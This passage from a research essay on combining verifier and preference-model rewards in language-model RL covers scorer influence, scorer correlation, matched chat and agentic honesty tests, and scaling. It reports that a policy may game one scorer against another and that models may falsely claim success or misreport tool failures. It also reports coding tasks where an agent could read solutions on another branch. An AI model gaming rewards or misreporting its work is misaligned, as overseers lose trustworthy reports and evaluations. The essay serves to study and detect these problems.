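The covariance and variance are calculated over the rollouts in one group, and the shares add up to 100%. In the earlier group of four invented coding answers, the verifier's share is 89% and the preference model's is 11%. In a group where every program fails, the preference model's share is 100%, however small its weight. An average over the batch would hide this, so developers should report all-fail groups separately.

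*Olmo 3* (2025) plots separate reward curves for maths, code, instruction following and two measures of general quality. Curves like these show whether each score is rising, but a score can rise even when its scorer has very little influence on the advantages.

It is also useful to track the correlation between scorers, which is −0.37 in the invented coding group. If it falls during training, the policy may have found answers that score well on one scorer and badly on another. Someone should read a sample of the answers that fail the verifier but get high preference scores, since these are the most informative. Scorers can also agree because they share a fault, which is why Mahmoud and colleagues kept judges from other model families out of the reward. In a routed run, where two scorers never grade the same answer, the angle between their gradients in each module can be a rough substitute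 for the correlation.

Honesty tests should come in matched pairs, one in chat and one in an agentic task. In the chat test, the model might attempt a problem it usually gets wrong and then say whether it solved it. In the agentic test, a tool would fail during a longer task, and the model would have to report what happened. If training with the preference model increases false claims in both, the habit has probably spread from one setting to the other. Developers should never reward the model on these tests. They should also avoid using the tests to choose between many checkpoints or reward weights, because repeated selection gradually turns a test into a training target.

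### Model size, training length and possible hosts

There is little evidence on whether interactions change with model size. Yin and colleagues repeated four of their runs on an 8-billion-parameter model and found a similar pattern, but they did not repeat the mixed run. Training length matters in their results. With 1,000 chat prompts, the preference model raised the AlpacaEval score to 34.8, about the same as the best verifier run (35.1). With 5,000 prompts and four times as many iterations, the score reached 61.2. A researcher who saw only the short run would have concluded that the choice of scorer hardly affects chat performance.

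*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) models pretraining error as falling with more data at a rate that depends on the data mixture. Suppose the error falls as $D^{-0.10}$ with one mixture and $D^{-0.11}$ with another, where $D$ is the amount of data relative to a point where the two errors are equal. The second mixture's error is 2% lower after a tenfold increase in data and 7% lower after a thousandfold increase. Pretraining has no scorers, so this is only an analogy, but if mixtures of scorers behave similarly, an interaction too weak to notice in a small experiment could become important in a long run.

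Researchers could run a larger test using some open releases. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes with a 9-billion-parameter starting model, training environments and reinforcement learning software. Researchers would first have to add a preference model and repair some of the tasks. Zarov and colleagues found that in 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the agent could read the solution on another branch of the repository.

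Nemotron 3.5 Super's training is closer to a production run. The model has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active at a time, and the joint stage of its training sends each prompt to a verifier or a reward model. That stage ran for 120 steps with 16 rollouts per prompt and 8,192 rollouts per batch, or nearly a million rollouts in total. NVIDIA has released datasets and recipes, and its training software is open source, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025).

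A leave-one-out test would have to measure honesty at the end of the joint stage, because NVIDIA then trained specialised teachers and distilled them into the model. One of those teachers was also trained to abstain when it did not know an answer, which could hide earlier damage to honesty. NVIDIA lists checkpoints for the base and finished models, but not for the fine-tuned model on which reinforcement learning started. Unless NVIDIA supplied that model, outside researchers would have to recreate it before they could test the effect of removing a scorer.
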